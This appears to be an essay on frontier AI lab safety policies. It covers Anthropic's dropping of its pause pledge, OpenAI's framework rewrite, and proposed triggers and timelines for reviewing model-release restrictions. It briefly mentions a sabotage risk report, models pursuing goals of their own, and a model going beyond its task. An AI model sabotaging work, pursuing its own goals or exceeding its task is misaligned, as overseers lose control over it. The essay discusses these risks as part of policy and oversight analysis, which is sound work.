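The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The company was also strengthening its monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. A company that rewrites a threshold just as it reaches it deserves suspicion, but less so if it makes large sacrifices at the same time. Readers of a new version should compare its thresholds with the old ones, because a company can add monitoring and also make a threshold harder to cross.

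### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is the most disputed revision of this kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

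Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had not followed. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade them and other companies to act, but policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
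- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The first two reasons are well supported, and both concern assumptions that had proved false. The biology trial described earlier illustrates the ambiguity, because developers had released stronger models by the time it was finished. The third reason is partly about cost and partly about whether the action is possible. But if a safeguard did not yet exist, the old policy already required waiting until it did. RAND's judgement shows that keeping the pledge could have been extremely expensive, but not that the pledge was mistaken.

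Competition was the reason Anthropic stressed most in the policy. It argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic loosened its rule because of a forecast. It could have kept the pledge until the forecast came true, because the old policy already had an escape clause for that case. In 2023, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version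 broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund nevertheless think that dropping the pledge was better than relying on the clause. Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund would rather a company be honest about what it will do than leave in place a promise it is likely to break.

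That is a good argument against letting Anthropic decide when its own escape clause applies, but a weaker one for removing the pledge, because the company could have let an independent body decide. Finding a suitable body would have been hard in February 2026, and Anthropic says no well-established organisations or procedures existed for reviewing its risk reports. But it could have kept the pledge while it looked for one.

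The timing is also a reason for doubt. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk that its models would pursue goals of their own. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. However, on the same day as the log entry, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had already done some of the work for an affirmative case.

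### The argument over the broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he grants that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

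Critics reply that Anthropic's staff encouraged that impression. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another critic writes that people made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, and that he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He had hoped that voluntary rules would lead to regulation, and had written about escape clauses years earlier.

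Anthropic probably had the formal right to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the text allowed it. But if employees described the policy as binding, people who relied on that description lost something when it changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now put no weight on any laboratory's safety commitments. A company that wants the benefits of a promise should make the exceptions as prominent as the promise. Version 3.0 is better in this respect, since it separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

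Anthropic gave up less than some of the criticism suggests. It kept its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also added regular risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company, and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

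The new policy requires stronger evidence for delaying a model than Anthropic relied on when it removed the pledge. Anthropic removed the pledge because a race among careless developers looked likely. But it promises to delay a highly capable model for safety only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. The promise doesn't apply in a close race with a rival whose safety is uncertain, which is probably the most common situation.

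### What changed after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of the company's investors, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, loosened one requirement so that Anthropic had to share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. It also required the company to disclose that it had made redactions in the public version.

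Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not count a model as crossing it if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. The company reasoned that progress might then continue at the same rate. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that figure compares progress with and without AI tools, it alone would not cross the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but outsiders should be able to see when a change of definition determines whether a model crosses the threshold.

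*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models by 30 November so that safety work could keep up. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The company said that no safety incident had prompted the delay to its next model's training, and that the extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

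These decisions count against the prediction that Anthropic would never again let safety interfere with business. They do not replace the pledge, because the company chose when to pause and can choose when to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He does not name a test result that would change his mind.

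Outside review has also improved since February. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes an agreement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. METR can publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask it to redact only information in a few predefined categories. This should make it harder for the company to misjudge a model without anyone noticing. But under version 3.4, changes to the policy still need approval only from Anthropic's board, in consultation with the trust, so METR can criticise the next revision but can't block it.

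### What should reopen a decision

A developer can avoid some of these disputes by recording its estimates when it first restricts or releases a model. Commey suggests estimating how long each group would wait for a substitute, how much ability the release would add by a stated date, and how many people could use the model for the first time. A reviewer can then see which estimate has changed without rearguing the whole decision.

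Four kinds of event should start a review.

| Event | What the reviewers should measure | Likely effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer, perhaps abroad, publishes new weights | Whether that model matches the restricted one on the dangerous task, and who can run it | Favours release if adversaries can already use the substitute |
| Running costs fall sharply | The price of one complete attempt at the task, including failures | Favours release if substitutes become cheap, but favours caution if unskilled attackers could now afford the model |
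| People remove or get around the safeguards | How much skill this takes, and how widely altered copies or working tricks have spread | Favours restriction of a hosted model and of any later open version |
| Promised fixes do not arrive | The share of serious flaws that users have actually patched | Favours a longer head start if repairs are under way, or a different set of defenders if they are not |

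Only the first of these events usually favours openness, and only the third consistently favours restriction, so the same review should be able to lead to either. An incident in which the model itself goes beyond its task should also start a review, which should cover internal use as well as release.

The developer should quantify the triggers in advance. Prices fall often, so a review after every 10% drop would waste attention. A better trigger is a drop large enough that it could plausibly move the estimated risk across the threshold for restriction. That might be a halving of the price for a model already close to the threshold, or a tenfold drop for one far below it.

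### Who calls the review, and how quickly it must run

The company should not be the only one able to call a review, because it may prefer not to hold one. A workable rule would give this power to the company's safety officer, its outside evaluators, and representatives of defenders who have been granted or refused access. Each would have to name the event that prompted the request and provide some evidence, which should discourage frivolous requests. None should need the chief executive's permission. The power Anthropic gave its trust is a partial precedent, but it covers the company's risk reports, not individual release decisions.

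The people who call a review should not decide its outcome alone. An evaluator may want more work, and a defender who was refused access would benefit from release. Two or three reviewers with no financial stake could hear from one person assigned to argue for changing the decision and another assigned to argue for keeping it. The reviewers should publish their conclusion, with dangerous details removed. If the company rejects it, the company should publish its reasons.

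Scheduled reviews alone are too slow. Suppose a company reviews its restrictions once a year and each review takes three months. A change that comes at a random time will wait an average of six months for the next review to begin, so the company will take nine months on average to respond. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The company could therefore spend months enforcing a restriction that no longer delayed anyone. Two one-month reviews a year would cut the average response time to four months. If the change triggers a one-month review, the response takes a month plus the time needed to notice the change.

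A month is a realistic time for a review. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, and it asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. The reviewers should start when the company does, because waiting for it to finish would stretch the process to two months. A first answer can come sooner, as when the British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 no more than eleven days after Moonshot announced the model.

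Some events require an even faster response. If someone publishes a simple way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer should be able to restrict the affected function within a day or two, on incomplete evidence, while the review continues. The developer should wait for the full review before taking an irreversible step such as publishing weights, even if a rival has just launched something similar.

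An emergency restriction needs an end date, because temporary measures tend to last longer than planned. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop their experiments on transmissible H5N1 for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. A developer could let each emergency restriction lapse after 30 days unless reviewers renew it for a stated reason. If they need more time, they should say what they are waiting to learn.
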